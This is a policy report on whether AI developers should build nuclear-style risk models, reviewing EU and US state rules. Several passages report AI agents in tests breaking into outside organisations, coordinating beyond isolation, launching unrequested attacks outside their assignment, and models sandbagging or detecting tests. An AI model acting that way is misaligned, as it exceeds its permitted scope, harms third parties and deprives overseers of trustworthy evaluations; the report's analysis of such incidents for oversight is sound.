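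Other researchers have worked on parts of the problem. The method paper by Murray and colleagues describes a proposal to combine evidence about threats and safeguards in a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also describes a study that drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and estimated how much AI lowered the cost of the most expensive steps. Another group estimated how much the risk of a deliberately caused epidemic would rise if AI gave more people the necessary skills.

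All of these approaches break a risk into parts rather than asking experts to estimate the total. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites older studies in which the detailed approach produced better estimates, but notes that they may not apply to AI. Even if the totals were no better, an inspector would still need the parts, because a single overall figure can't show how much a particular safeguard reduces the risk.

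### What could narrow the range?

Some inputs are fairly easy to measure. If testers send 1,000 disguised requests and the filter misses 20, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%. That is much narrower than a tenfold range, though it applies only to the kinds of disguises the testers thought of. A developer could estimate the number of serious attempts by having people review a random sample of traffic, including requests that raised no alarm.

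The chance of harm after both safeguards fail is much harder to estimate. In the misuse example, both fail 0.4 times a year. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of harm is no more than 1% would require following about 300 such cases without finding harm in any. That would take one developer 750 years, or ten similar developers 75 years if they pooled their records. Estimates of this last step will therefore depend on judgement for a long time, which is a good argument for ending the calculation earlier, at the frequency of undetected help.

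Real-world totals can at least expose large errors. Murray and colleagues note in their method paper that if a model predicts AI will increase damage tenfold and annual losses barely change, its makers should review it. They also note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. But a short period without disasters can't distinguish between small probabilities, as with the reactor record after Three Mile Island.

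Measurements also go out of date quickly. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% in May 2024, and Murray and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in the simulations they ran in October 2025. The NRC can go six years or more without significantly updating a plant model, but an AI risk model that old would describe products no longer on sale. SaferAI's approach partly solves this by linking risk to test scores instead of to a named AI system, so analysts can enter a new score without starting again. This stops working once an AI model solves every exercise, because the score can't rise any further.

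### Incidents and simulated attacks as data

The incidents of 2026 are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear precursors. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

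Whether these were precursors depends on the end state, which has not been defined. If the end state is a break-in at an outside organisation, they were the accident itself. If it is loss of life or a billion dollars of damage, they were precursors, and an analyst would ask how likely the remaining barriers were to fail as well.

A risk model should also cover the developers' own tests, where the incidents happened. A model limited to misuse by customers would have missed these incidents, much as the first IPEs missed fires. The agents at OpenAI plainly did not act independently. A model that gave each of 1,200 agents a separate 1% chance of joining an attack would predict about 12 participants and treat 700 as practically impossible. Analysts would do better to treat such a group as one system with a shared cause of failure.

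Calculating the rate of incidents requires knowing how many tests ended without trouble. Three breaches in 100 tests would be alarming, and three in 100,000 much less so. Developers would therefore have to record uneventful tests as carefully as incidents.

Simulations can supply that missing total. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters for hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

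These are conditional probabilities, which an event tree requires. They apply to a particular task, in a simulated network, without the filters. To estimate how often such attacks would happen in practice, an analyst would also need to know how often agents receive similar tasks and how often the filters fail. If the filters missed 2% of these attacks, for example, Astra's rate would fall to about 0.6% of runs.

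However, a rate measured in tests may not hold in real use. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that more capable models can detect testing and adapt to it, which pumps cannot do. The gap between the two OpenAI models also shows that one model's results may be a poor guide to another's. A developer that replaced Sol with Astra but kept the old figure in its risk model would understate the rate for this step by a factor of more than four.

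## What must AI developers already analyse and report?

No law yet requires a frontier AI developer to build a risk model that an inspector could rerun with one safeguard switched off, but several laws require parts of that work. Five features made the nuclear models useful to the NRC: a systematic search for accident scenarios, estimated likelihoods, submission to the regulator, upkeep, and independent checking. European Union rules now cover some part of each. American states require less, except that Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

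### A short duty and a long code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The central duty, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". This includes risks from developing and using a model as well as from releasing it, so in principle the duty applies to internal tests like those in which AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026. The provision does not specify a method for assessing or mitigating these risks.

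The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies one. Independent experts spent nine months drafting it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to AI models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the training threshold might soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission changed it.

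Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55, a developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Following a European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, as far as the standard covers the duty, but Article 55 attaches no such presumption to the Code. A company that signs therefore has a recognised way to argue that it has obeyed the law, but the Commission can still conclude that it has not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

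### Scenarios, with numbers optional

A signatory starts by listing the systemic risks that could come from its AI model. The list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; people losing control of the AI model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The signatory then writes scenarios for each risk and models the pathways by which the harm could happen, which is close to drawing an event tree.

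The developer decides how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, as long as they are "appropriate". The NRC gave licensees less discretion, because it required them to report accident sequences above set frequency thresholds. The Code has no equivalent threshold, and could not easily have one, because developers do not have to calculate frequencies.

Developers have to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they can express the estimate in numbers, words or a mixture of the two. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a matrix with the entries "unlikely" and "high", and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

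A risk estimate given in words is of little use for rating how serious a broken safeguard is. Suppose two developers both describe a harm as unlikely, but one means a 5% chance and the other means 0.05%. A fault that makes the harm five times as likely raises the first figure to 25% and the second to 0.25%. The increase is 100 times larger in the first case, but a regulator would read "unlikely" in both original assessments. The second developer could reasonably still call the harm unlikely after the fault.

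The Code will arguably come to require numerical risk estimates. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods, and the glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted best practice. If quantitative methods like SaferAI's mature, a purely verbal estimate might no longer qualify. This seems a weak basis for enforcement at present, because the same provision gives a one-word score as an example of an acceptable estimate.

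The decision to release an AI model also depends less on likelihood than it might appear. A developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, using criteria that it writes and justifies itself. For the four fixed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the AI model can do. It may add risk estimates to these tiers but doesn't have to. Switching off an AI model's monitoring would not change its capabilities, so a tier based only on capability would not change either. The Code partly compensates for this by requiring a safety margin that allows for people circumventing or disabling safeguards.

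Licensees had similar freedom to define "vulnerability" in the IPEs. The Code is stricter because a signatory must at least state its criteria, justify them and apply them to every risk it identifies.

### What reaches the regulator

Before releasing an AI model, a signatory must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report must contain the results of the risk modelling, the risk estimates, the test results, a description of the safeguards and their limitations, and a detailed case for why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail. The signatory normally sends the AI Office the unredacted report by the release date. Under some conditions, a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to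 15 business days later.

One requirement comes close to what an inspector would need. The developer must compare the AI model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full capabilities. If the developer quantified both risks, the AI Office could see roughly how much the safeguards achieve together, but not how much each one contributes.

The imaginary developer from the previous section shows the difference. Its filter missed 2% of attempts at misuse and its monitoring missed 20% of those that got past the filter, which gave a frequency of harm of 0.004 a year. With neither safeguard, 100 attempts a year with a 1% chance of harm each would give 1 a year. Now take a second developer whose filter misses 20% and whose monitoring misses 2%. Its two totals are identical:

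100 × 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.004 a year with safeguards, and 1 a year without

But switching off the monitoring for 30 days adds about 0.0013 to the expected number of harmful events at the first developer and 0.016 at the second. The same fault is about 12 times as serious at the second developer, and comparing their totals would not reveal this difference.

Signatories keep further records that the AI Office can request, including detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards. This resembles the NRC's two-tier system for the IPEs, except that the NRC wanted the risk calculations to be reproducible from the retained records. The Code sets a reproducibility standard for tests of AI models but not for the risk estimates that developers derive from those tests.

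A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of its AI model's involvement, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The final report must include the root cause and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A precursor program could draw on these reports, but it would have less data than the NRC's, because companies have to report data on near misses only where these seem connected to a serious incident. A near miss on its own can oblige a developer to update its Model Report, but only if it materially weakens the case that the risk is acceptable.

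### Upkeep

The Code has stricter rules for keeping risk analyses up to date than the NRC has ever had. A developer that deliberately changes an AI model in a way that undermines its safety case must reassess the risks and update the Model Report before releasing the change. It must also update the report within a reasonable time after other events that undermine the case, such as a serious incident or a substantial change in how people use the AI model. For its most capable AI models, it must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with a log of the changes. By comparison, owners of nuclear plants with combined licences have up to four years between upgrades of their PRAs.

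A developer can skip a six-monthly update if the AI model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. That exemption is a little too generous, because risk can grow while an AI model stays the same. If the number of serious misuse attempts doubled, the frequency of harm in the example would double too. The general duty to update would cover this increase only if the developer noticed that its assessment had become materially inaccurate.

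### Who checks the analysis

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a wiki article, explains that signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their AI models. A developer is exempt if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

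These are useful checks on what an AI model can do, but the evaluators do not have to review the developer's scenarios or its estimates of likelihood. A comparable nuclear inspection would test a plant's pumps without reviewing its PRA.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate an AI model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or because the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The procedure for these evaluations, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August 2026. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to depend on companies'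 accounts.

This resembles the NRC's decision to build SPAR, which was also made for the sake of independence. But a test environment only measures what an AI model does under given conditions. To estimate how much a fault at a developer had raised the risk, the Commission would also need to build a model that, like SPAR, combines such measurements into the frequency of an accident.

Staffing may be the tighter limit. The NRC allowed six person-months to review each IPE submission. Suppose ten developers each had one leading AI model and reported on it every six months. If the AI Office spent as long on each report, the work would occupy ten people full-time, which is manageable. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, partly because the work requires unusually good technical people. If the rules covered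 hundreds of AI models, even a unit of that size could not review them all so closely.

### The power to demand answers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and used it before the end of the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. In one, the Commission asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that requests went to more than 30 companies after the summer's break-ins, but that figure overstates the attention to safety because it refers to the copyright and training data requests. In October the Commission was still reviewing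 replies, and Arab48 notes that a request does not establish any violation.

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mätzler is more likely to be right because his firm represents AI developers and he quotes the requests' heading, "Simple request for information". Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a developer of a general-purpose AI model "shall supply the information requested", although companies can decline a simple request about some other AI products. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply or giving misleading answers.

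The NRC has a similar power under section 50.54(f) to ask questions that a company must answer. Unlike nuclear licensees, AI developers do not answer under oath and have no operating licence to lose, but in serious cases the European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. For a large developer, that threat may be comparable to losing a licence.

The two powers differ more in purpose. In 1988 the NRC used its power to prompt studies that many licensees had not yet done, at plants it already considered safe enough. Article 91 covers documents that developers must already have, plus any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". If the Commission used it to demand a numerical risk model, a developer that signed the Code could reply that the Code allows estimates in words, so numbers are not necessary to judge whether it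 complies. The Commission might have a better case against a company that hasn't signed, because it has to prove that its own method is adequate. The NRC's staff faced a similar limit when they concluded that requiring a PRA of every plant would take a new regulation.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first such law in the country. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk and update it every year. Before deploying a frontier AI model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

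California receives less information than the AI Office does. According to the California Legislature, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its AI models. This requirement does cover internal use, where the July 2026 incidents began. But a summary is much less detailed than the event trees that licensees sent the NRC, and the state could not use it to check a calculation.

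SB 53 gives AI risk models an agreed end state, which they have lacked. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* puts the threshold for a catastrophe at about 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. An analyst could estimate the chance of such a catastrophe within a year, and developers could compare their estimates. SB 53 does not require this estimate or set an acceptable level for it.

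In California, New York and Illinois, the definition also excludes risk from information that is already public in much the same form, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. This avoids counting some of the harm that would have happened anyway, but it does not cover cases where a user turns from one developer's AI model to another's.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a plan for severe risks and update it every year. Cooley (2026) adds that they must make disclosures resembling a registration and help pay for administering the system. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar. Neither New York nor California requires independent audits, and Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

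Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026 to fill that gap. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The law sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence and for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its other duties largely match those in California and New York. Developers must review their frameworks every year and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.

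Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audit tests whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for frameworks. An auditor could discover that a company had promised continuous monitoring but left it off for 30 days, and would not have to estimate how much this mattered. A developer might also be tempted to promise less, since modest commitments are easier to keep. The law limits this by requiring frameworks to address certain subjects, including cybersecurity and the risks of internal use, but a company can address a subject without committing to much.

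### The two missing features

| Feature | EU AI Act and Code | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for scenarios | Scenarios for every identified risk, including four fixed ones | Assessment under the developer's own framework or plan | Assessment under the developer's own framework |
| Estimated likelihoods | Required, but words are enough | No numerical estimate required | No numerical estimate required |
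| Submission to a regulator | Full Model Report | Mostly public documents; California also receives summaries on internal use | Mostly public documents, plus incident reports |
| Upkeep | After material changes, and usually every six months for leading AI models | Framework or plan updated yearly | Framework reviewed yearly |
| Independent checking | Outside tests of AI models, with exemptions; the Commission may run its own | No audit required | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 |

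The European rules already match or exceed the 1988 letter on three of the five features: the search for scenarios, submission and upkeep. The comparison is least certain for the search for scenarios, because it depends heavily on what developers and the AI Office accept as an appropriate set.

No law or code in the table requires numerical likelihoods. Developers may produce them voluntarily, as most nuclear licensees did after 1988, but the licensees had a mature method and practical reasons to want the results. None of the laws or codes requires an independent review of the risk estimates either. Evaluators under the Code examine the AI model, and auditors in Illinois will examine whether the company keeps its promises. The closest nuclear equivalent to an independent review of risk estimates is the peer review of PRAs.

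## Should regulators require AI developers to build and maintain risk models?

A new mandate would mainly add numerical likelihoods, independent review of those numbers, and a model that analysts could rerun with one safeguard switched off, all of which the European rules lack. The most direct proposal comes from SaferAI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which regulators require developers to model their risks and independent experts audit the models. Regulators then compare the results with limits on acceptable risk before allowing a release. This is one possible arrangement, and it leaves policymakers to set the limits. SaferAI develops such models itself, so it has some interest in the demand for them.

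Regulators have good reason to require risk models, but not yet to base decisions on the models' estimates. A sensible mandate would first require scenarios and measurements of how well safeguards work. The risk estimates would affect the rating of a finding only after they had passed certain tests.

### What a mandate would add

A general rule can require a developer to have two safeguards, but it can't reveal whether both depend on the same component. A developer could comply while running its filter and its account monitoring on the same classifier, so that one way of disguising misuse would defeat both. A systematic search requires people to trace such dependencies. Engineers at the FitzPatrick nuclear plant found a weakness of this kind by tracing components back to their power supplies.

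The argument for requiring each developer to build its own risk model is weaker for faults that many developers share. In 2026, OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests. A simple rule requiring developers to isolate test environments might address that fault with less effort than having ten developers search for it separately.

A developer's own staff would also learn from building the model. The people who train a filter, watch accounts and respond to incidents may work in separate teams, and to draw one event tree together, each team would have to state what it expects of the others. The NRC asked licensees to use their own engineers for a similar reason. This benefit is hard to measure, and most of it is lost if a consultant writes the model and nobody at the company reads it.

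A common format would make developers easier to compare and let each developer compare its own risks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that risk estimates can put different dangers into the same units, such as expected deaths or financial damage. Limits on what an AI model can do have no common unit, so a company might set one limit for persuasion and another for autonomy without noticing that the first allows far more risk.

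Regulators can compare risk estimates only if everyone counts the same things. According to Koessler and colleagues' review of other industries, American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but anyone who compared one operator's debris figure with another's total would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The Individual Plant Examinations (IPEs) had too few common rules about what to count, so regulators should settle these definitions before requiring AI developers to report numbers.

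The last argument for a mandate is that nobody can find out whether an AI risk model rates findings sensibly until someone builds one. Developers could begin voluntarily, and Wisakanto and colleagues have published a workbook for that purpose. But a company that publishes a candid estimate of the harm it might cause invites criticism that competitors that publish nothing avoid, and a mandate would remove that disadvantage.

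### Too few failures to count

The most common objection is that nobody has enough data. Koessler and colleagues call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds, because past incidents provide little evidence and analysts have to rely on modelling and expert judgement. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that AI has caused too few deaths so far to project a good trend, and that even a good trend would describe present technology, while the worry is about future systems.

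In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI existential risk. They call producing such estimates "pseudo-quantification".

These criticisms are persuasive when applied to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They apply much less to the chance that a filter will miss a disguised request, which testers can measure now and which an inspector needs in order to rate a broken filter.

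Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's belief and adjust it as evidence arrives. As an invented example, say an expert thinks a filter misses 2% of attempts, and holds this view about as firmly as someone who had seen one miss in 50 tests. Testers then find ten misses in 200. The combined estimate is:

(1 + 10) ÷ (50 + 200) = 4.4%

If the testers had found 100 misses in 2,000 tests, the estimate would be 4.9%, and the expert's opinion would hardly affect it. But for a step that nobody has ever observed, such as an epidemic that follows from an AI model's advice, there are no data to combine with the expert's opinion, so the calculation returns that opinion unchanged.

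This is a good reason to end the developer's model at the point where its AI gives undetected help with a serious attack. Another reason, from Koessler and colleagues, is that companies know what their AI systems can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about society's weak points. Neither could model the whole chain alone. A developer could estimate how often its safeguards would fail, and a government agency could estimate what would follow.

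A mandate would also produce some of the missing data. Koessler and colleagues urge regulators and companies to record near misses and small-scale harm. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, serious-incident reports in Europe are meant to help identify and reduce systemic risk, and to counter AI companies' information advantage.

### Models that go out of date

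AI systems change so much faster than reactors that a risk model built over three years, as the NRC allowed for the IPEs, would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

The best reply is that the structure of a risk model changes more slowly than its inputs. If a developer improves its filter, the analyst replaces one number. A new product that lets an AI model run code on a customer's computer would require a new branch, but most of the tree would stay the same.

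How often the inputs need updating depends on how precise the ratings have to be. If the risk from some scenario doubled every six months, an estimate would be too low by a factor of two just before each half-yearly update. On a scale where each band is ten times as wide as the one below, as with the NRC's colours, that error would put about 30% of findings in too low a band. With yearly updates, the error would reach a factor of four and about 60% of findings would be in too low a band. Half-yearly updates are therefore barely adequate in a fast-moving area, and it would help to also require an update whenever a safeguard or product changes significantly.

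Touzet and colleagues raise the harder problem that AI models may come to hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging). If a model does this, its test results no longer reflect how it behaves in use, and updating more often would only repeat the error. No current modelling technique solves this. A regulator that finds good evidence of sandbagging should stop using numerical ratings for that AI model until testers can trust their measurements again.

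### Attackers who adapt

The nuclear examinations offer little help with modeling deliberate attacks, because the NRC left sabotage out of them. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. If the first 100 attempts fail, the attackers learn from them before the 101st. A model that treats the attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the chance that one eventually does.

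Attackers also look for the weakest route. Suppose a developer's chat service lets through 0.4% of serious attempts at misuse, and its service for programmers lets through 4%. If attackers split evenly between the two, 2.2% of attempts succeed. Once they learn which service is weaker, they all use it and 4% succeed. Tightening the chat filter would then not reduce the success rate, although a model that assumed an even split would show an improvement. An AI risk model should therefore report the weakest route as well as the average.

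Other industries quantify the risk of attacks. Touzet and colleagues describe a method called FAIR, popular with insurers, that simulates how much money an organisation may lose to cyberattacks in a year. They add that analysts often assume the risks are independent and extreme losses are limited, and that both assumptions can make the estimated loss too low. FAIR's popularity shows that insurers find these estimates useful, but not that the estimates are accurate.

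A more modest approach is to assume the attack happens, as precursor analysts do with a loss of offsite power, and ask whether the safeguards would stop it. This is enough to compare two faults unless one attracts more attackers, which the analyst would have to consider separately.

A good risk model is also dangerous, because attackers could use it to choose where to strike. The NRC has restricted public access to its plant risk models since 2001. An AI regulator would have to do the same, so fewer outsiders could check its work.

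### Numbers tuned to please

A company will want a low risk estimate if that lets it release a product. Koessler and colleagues warn that uncertainty gives companies room to produce the result they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

Analysts have considerable room to shade the result of a risk model. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has. The chance that all five happen is 3.1%. If an analyst shades each step down to 30%, which would not look outrageous for any single step, the overall chance falls to 0.24%, about 13 times lower. On a scale where each band covers a factor of ten, that would move the finding down by at least one band.

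Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much AI helps someone obtain a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. This prevents any one person from biasing every estimate in the chain, though each assessor may still know which answer the company prefers. It would also help if reviewers could run the model themselves, replacing one doubtful input at a time to see which ones the conclusion depends on.

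Numbers reported in good faith can also mislead, because people tend to give a figure too much weight when it looks precise, which Touzet and colleagues describe as "quantitative bias". An estimate for a finding should therefore come with a range, and the rating should indicate when that range crosses into another band. The NRC's dissent panel asked for much the same in 2002.

Koessler and colleagues concluded in 2024 that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies should rely mainly on limits on what an AI model can do. At the time, three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published policies with such limits. Europe's Code of Practice has since made these limits a standard commitment. Estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so the reason for caution about risk thresholds remains.

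Even with perfect estimates, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a 100,000-fold difference, depending on the industry and country. Rating findings is easier than approving releases in this respect, because an inspector can rank two faults without deciding how much total risk is tolerable, but someone would still have to set the boundaries between rating bands.

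### What it would cost

At the NRC's 1988 estimate of 8,100 person-hours per response, which covered everything from studying the requirements to writing the report, the 75 submissions would have taken:

75 × 8,100 = 607,500 hours

That is about 290 person-years of work (at 2,080 hours a year) for the whole American industry. The estimate was a forecast and may have been too low.

Ten AI developers doing the same amount of work would need 81,000 hours in total, or about 39 person-years. Updates would soon take more work than the first study. If each half-yearly update took a quarter of the original effort, a developer would spend 4,050 hours a year on updates, or about two full-time jobs.

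AI models may well be harder to analyse than reactors, so suppose all these figures are ten times too low and each hour costs $300. The first study would then cost a developer about $24 million, and upkeep about $12 million a year. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.24% and 0.12% of revenue. A company with annual revenue of $50 million could not afford either, which is a good reason to apply the requirement only to the largest developers.

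Developers may find it harder to recruit experts than to fund the work. SaferAI recruited only nine for its cyberattack estimates, and Murray and colleagues had one expert review each of their baseline models. If ten developers each wanted nine experts for each of nine scenarios twice a year, they would have to fill 1,620 places on expert panels. Much of that work would be duplicated, because estimates such as the number of criminals who attack small companies are the same for every developer. If the developers shared panels, they would have to fill only 162 places.

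### Simpler protections

Risk modelling could also draw effort away from simpler safety work. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program certifies that submarines can stay watertight and recover from flooding. Touzet and colleagues explain that it accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, and excludes probabilistic risk assessments from certification because nobody can verify them. Different people control a submarine's design, its materials, and its construction and testing, so that each can check the others. Analysts do use probabilities for new hazards that lack such evidence, as one study did for fires in lithium-ion batteries.

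Regulators should require several AI safeguards whether or not they require risk models, because an inspector can check them without estimating anything. For example, an inspector can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, or whether two people must approve switching off the monitoring. Regulators should also forbid a developer to delay a cheap repair while it works out how much the fault matters.

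Fixed rules and probabilities can be used together, and all five industries that Touzet and colleagues examined use both. The researchers argue that AI also needs both, and that the probability of the very worst harms "*must* be zero". Other industries do not meet that standard. In the researchers' aviation example, an aircraft must still be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. This rule guards against one cause of crashes but does not reduce the chance of a crash to zero. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody can yet give firm guarantees about how current AI models will behave, and they want more research into systems that developers could prove are safe.

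Regulators also should not wait for estimates before they act. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) imagines scientists telling the head of an agency that a new technology carries a substantial risk of enormous harm, but that they cannot quantify the risk with any precision. He argues that policymakers should address AI's risks now despite this kind of uncertainty. An unfinished risk model should not excuse a developer from a safety requirement.

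Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies how countries use nuclear material, would not suit AI. It argues instead for a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, strict audits and comprehensive risk assessments. This is an argument against one kind of international inspection, and a developer could meet its demand for a comprehensive risk assessment with the sort of model that the NRC's licensees built.

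### Four ways to do it

A regulator that wants risk analysis from AI developers has at least four options:

| Option | Could it help rate a broken safeguard? | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time examination by request | Yes, until the system changes | Shows quickly whether the work is feasible | Soon out of date |
| Standing duty to maintain a model | Yes, if reviewers can rerun it | Follows changes and accumulates data | Developers choose the inputs |
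| Models built by the regulator | Yes | Independent of the companies | Depends on company data and scarce experts |
| Safety cases without overall probabilities | Partly: it shows which argument fails | Avoids numbers that nobody can support | Its authors set out to show that the system is safe |

A one-time examination would follow the 1988 letter most closely, but it would share the letter's main defect, which is that the results go out of date. Many IPEs were outdated by 1997, and an AI examination might be outdated within months. It would still be a good trial, because two or three developers could each analyse one product and the regulator would learn which definitions caused confusion before it wrote a permanent rule.

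A standing duty suits the pace of AI better than a one-time examination. Regulators could not rely on the rewards that led many nuclear plants to keep their models current, so the duty would have to include regular updates. A company could still update its risk model on schedule without using it. Auditors could check for this by asking for an example of a decision the company changed because of the model.

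Regulators could build the models themselves, as the NRC did. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may need to make their own estimates to check those of companies. But the NRC relied on licensees for much of its information, and its plants changed slowly over decades. A cheaper option would be for the regulator to keep one general model of misuse and enter each developer's measured failure rates into it. Spain's nuclear regulator did something similar when it adapted a generic reactor model to a particular plant. With one general model, an AI regulator could change any assumption without having to understand ten different models.

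The fourth option is the safety case, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to build into their safety policies. The developer states a claim, such as that an AI model is safe to release, then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Touzet and colleagues argue that this does not replace a risk model, because the developer looks for the smallest body of evidence that would justify the claim, not for every way that harm could happen. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that such documents encourage people to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Developers also sometimes replace an untestable claim with a similar testable one that may not be equivalent.

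A safety case is good at showing what a safeguard is for. If monitoring fails, a reader can find each claim that relied on it, but can't tell whether the risk has risen by 10% or tenfold. Adding probabilities to the claims doesn't easily fix this. If a conclusion needs 20 independent claims to be true, and the authors are 99% sure of each, they should be only 82% sure of the conclusion, and the remaining 18% is doubt about the argument rather than an estimate of harm.

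These options work better together than alone. Regulators should probably require the largest developers to maintain risk models on an ongoing basis, and keep a simple general model of their own. Each developer could then use its risk model as evidence in the safety case for each release. A one-time examination at a few companies would be the natural first step.

### A staged path

The three-stage path below is this report's own, not a proposal by any regulator or researcher mentioned above, and its pass marks are only suggestions. The regulator would move from one stage to the next when the work passed a test, not on a fixed date.

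Developers would start with scenarios without probabilities. For each one, they would list the safeguards in order, the evidence that each works, and anything that could disable several at once. Inspectors would rate findings by how many independent safeguards remained, how long the fault lasted and how bad the outcome could have been. These are the main ingredients of a risk calculation, so inspectors would be practising for the later stages. Even if developers never went beyond this stage, the search might justify its cost by revealing inexpensive repairs, as many of the IPEs seem to have done.

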